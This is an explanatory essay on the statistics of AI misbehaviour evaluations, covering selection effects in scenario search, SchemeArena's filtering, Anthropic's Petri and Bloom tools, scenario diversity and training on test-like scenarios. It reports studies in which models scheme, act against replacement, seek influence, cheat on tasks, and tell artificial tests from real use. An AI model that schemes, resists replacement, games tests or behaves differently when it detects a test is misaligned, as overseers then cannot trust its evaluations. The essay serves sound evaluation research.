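Researchers search in this way because models rarely misbehave in the first scenario anyone writes. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) typically saw no misbehavior in the first versions of their scenarios and had to modify them. They warn that this can lead to *circular analysis*, in which researchers select material because it produced a result and then treat that result as a discovery.

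Suppose researchers keep rewriting a scenario that threatens a model with replacement until the model misbehaves. They then remove the threat, leave everything else alone, and see less misbehaviour. They had tuned all the other details with the threat in place, so almost any change would probably have lowered the rate. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The drop alone therefore doesn't show that the model was trying to preserve itself.

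Järviniemi and colleagues, who also work at UK AISI, tried to prevent this by changing how they searched. They chose 12 factors, such as whether the instructions gave the model a goal, and built 11 environments where these could vary independently. Whenever they revised an environment to get more misbehaviour, they tested the revision on random combinations of factors and randomly chosen models, so that the revisions would not favour any one combination. They then measured how much each factor changed the odds of misbehaviour, and put less weight on the absolute rates, which the search would have inflated.

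UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* ran 23 models 628,653 times in total. Giving the model a goal, and setting up a conflict between its goal and people's goals, had some of the largest effects, each a factor of roughly 1.5. Plain instructions not to do anything people would disapprove of also had a large effect.

These results look more general than they are because the many runs came from only 11 environments, some of them variations on the same story. When Järviniemi and colleagues pooled the data, they gave each pair of model and environment its own baseline but assumed that each factor had the same effect in every pair. The same assumption made intercepts-only models unreliable in research on reading.

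In separate analyses of each model in each environment, goals and goal conflicts that had a significant effect increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly general, at least in environments that researchers have tuned to produce misbehaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues say it is unclear how well their results apply to more natural environments.

### Four hundred scenarios and a filter

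Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, used far more scenarios. Earlier tests had a few dozen at most. For example, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, varied the stakes and other conditions in four settings. Ruan and colleagues produced 400 scenarios by a stated procedure:

1. They started with 1,334 software tools in 28 categories. GPT-5 proposed 935 combinations of categories that seemed to offer opportunities for scheming.
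2. They also varied the kind of harm that could result and the long-term goal, such as self-preservation or gaining influence.
3. Three language models wrote the scenarios. Each had a workplace, a role, a set of files and a harmless short-term task that the agent was supposed to be able to complete honestly.
4. Four models acted in the scenarios, with a long-term goal and a light hint that encouraged them to pursue it.
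5. A judge model read the results. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one of the four models had schemed in it.

In the main experiment, they ran five models on the 400 scenarios and separately varied the long-term goal, the pressure on the agent, the hints and the monitoring. With all four switched off, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. An assigned long-term goal had the largest effect, raising the rate to between 74% and 81% in four of the models.

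These percentages describe a selected set of scenarios, because of the filter in the last step. If each of the four models has a 5% chance of scheming in a scenario, the scenario has a 19% chance of passing the filter. If each has a 50% chance, the scenario has a 94% chance of passing. Suppose 80% of the scenarios are of the first kind and 20% are of the second. The average rate of scheming is then 14% before the filter and 30% after it, even if researchers rerun every surviving scenario from scratch.

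The filter inflates the rate more when the scenarios differ more in their chance of producing scheming. If they all had the same chance, the filter would discard scenarios at random and wouldn't inflate the rate. Having 400 scenarios makes the estimate for this selected set fairly precise, but doesn't bring it closer to the rate before selection.

The filter can also exaggerate the effect of the long-term goal, because every scenario passed it with a goal in place. This is the circular analysis that Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid. Suppose that models with a goal scheme half the time in a random half of the scenarios and never in the rest, and that models without a goal do the same in an unrelated random half. Both rates are 25% overall, so the goal makes no difference on average. But the filter keeps only scenarios from the first half, where models scheme 50% of the time with a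 goal and 25% without one.

Selection probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The gap in SchemeArena is much larger than the one in this example, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that goals mattered despite their precautions. But in their study a goal multiplied the odds of misbehaviour by about 1.5, whereas the figures from SchemeArena imply a factor of at least six.

The assigned goals may explain some of the difference. In SchemeArena, the goal may be to avoid being replaced or to gain influence, and covertly pursuing it counts as scheming. A model that follows its instructions closely may therefore get a higher scheming score. Summerfield and colleagues raised a similar objection to earlier studies.

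Scoring errors and flawed scenarios could also raise the rates. People checked a sample of runs and found that about one in six of those the judge had flagged were not scheming, so some scenarios may have passed the filter by mistake. Human raters also scored 40 of the scenarios on whether the task was solvable, and the average was only 2.7 out of 4. If an agent can't complete its task honestly, its misbehaviour is weaker evidence of a general tendency to scheme.

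### Petri and Bloom

AI developers also use language models to generate tests. Anthropic released two tools for this in 2025, Petri in October and Bloom in December. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

To use Petri, a researcher writes a *seed instruction* describing a situation to explore. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation with the model under test, playing the user and inventing the results of any tool calls. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript.

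Anthropic's *Petri* came with 111 seed scenarios, and *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number to 181. Two auditors each ran every scenario once, and three judges scored every transcript, so each model tested received 1,086 scores from only 181 scenarios.

The seeds are also not a random sample. Anthropic recommends brainstorming widely, then trying drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily. This helps find seeds that can produce a behaviour, but it is another way of selecting on the outcome. Anthropic acknowledges that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly elicit each behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary", so it recommends using the scores mainly to compare models. Comparisons can still mislead if the seeds happen to suit one model's weaknesses better than another's.

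Petri is for exploring many kinds of behaviour, while Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often one specified behaviour occurs. In Bloom's four stages, a model analyses a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios meant to elicit it, plays the user and the tools in each scenario, and scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more counts as an occurrence. For their published benchmarks, Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, with three sets of 100 runs for each combination of model and behaviour. They used Claude Opus 4.1 for every stage.

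The rates generally differed little between the three sets. This shows that Opus 4.1 produces similar tests each time, but another model might produce different ones. In a separate experiment, Gupta and colleagues had several models write questions about politics. GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral questions, while Grok 4's more often had a Democratic slant. Changing the model that played the user also shifted the scores substantially. In generalizability theory, the generating model is a facet, and the benchmarks used only one level of it.

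Some comparisons between models may hold despite such changes. Gupta and colleagues tested whether models favour their own work and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased of four Claude models in nearly every configuration. The ranking of the other three depended more on the settings, especially on how much reasoning the evaluating model used.

### Whether machine-written scenarios count as a sample

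Machine-written scenarios are a sample from a definite population, which is everything a particular model would write in response to a particular prompt, minus whatever the researchers filter out. Similarly, in the competition study, Huber and colleagues drew experiments at random from those that researchers had proposed. A rate measured on machine-written scenarios applies to the population they came from, but that population may be much less varied than the situations agents meet in practice.

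A large set of runs can contain few distinct scenarios. With Bloom's diversity setting at 0.2, for example, 50 runs consist of ten distinct scenarios and four variations of each. If results from versions of the same scenario correlate at 0.5, the 50 runs provide about as much information as 17 independent scenarios. If the versions always give the same result, the runs provide only as much information as ten.

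*Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) uses software to check for repetition. The software stores each approved scenario as a list of numbers representing its meaning, and flags new ones that are too close to those stored. Added tags help it catch scenarios that look different but tempt the tested model in the same way. A model then revises the rejected drafts. This prevents near-duplicates, but it can't add a kind of situation that the generating model never produces.

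Human reviewers usually rate each scenario separately, which can identify bad scenarios but can't show whether the whole set is varied. Automatic expansion produced 960 of the 1,072 scenarios in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), and two people rated 160 of those for realism, correct labelling and suitable tools. They gave the same pass-or-fail verdict on 147.

Researchers can make scenarios more varied by combining sources or by starting from real material. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) uses scenarios from Bloom and Petri, along with others that people wrote, partly based on documented incidents. *AutoHoney* places opportunities for misbehaviour in real codebases instead of artificial settings. If researchers drew the codebases at random from those where companies use agents, the results would apply to a population that matters in practice, though the opportunities would still be invented.

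Real material also makes a test harder for a model to recognize. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. The average realism score, which measures how hard the audits were to distinguish from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. How often models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. The artificial setting may therefore not have distorted the results for cheating much, although the improved audits were still often distinguishable from real use.

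### Training on the test

A test with a few scenarios becomes harder to interpret once developers train a model on similar ones. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used Claude to generate tens of thousands of scenarios with the same basic structure as three existing tests. Each scenario gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in these scenarios reduced its average misbehaviour rate on the tests from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples included more reasoning about ethics, and to about 1% with a larger set of examples. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

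Kutasov and colleagues had more success with conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked the model for advice. These were much less like the tests, in which the model itself faces the dilemma. Training on them improved the test results as much as the largest set of imitation scenarios did, with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best of those compared in a broader audit. The better result may be due to the quality of the advice as well as the difference in situation, since a version of the data without the final round of rewriting worked far less well on the tests.

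The imitation scenarios were numerous but all had the same plot, which probably limited what the model learned from them. It also means that a low misbehavior score on that plot after training could show either that the model behaves better in general or that it learned how to act in that kind of story. Only tests unlike the training material can distinguish these explanations.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on such scenarios, and it almost never misbehaved in one of the original tests. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. Opus 4.5 had a misbehavior rate of 0% on the original tests, but Kutasov and colleagues caution that this result, too, applies only to the situations they tested.
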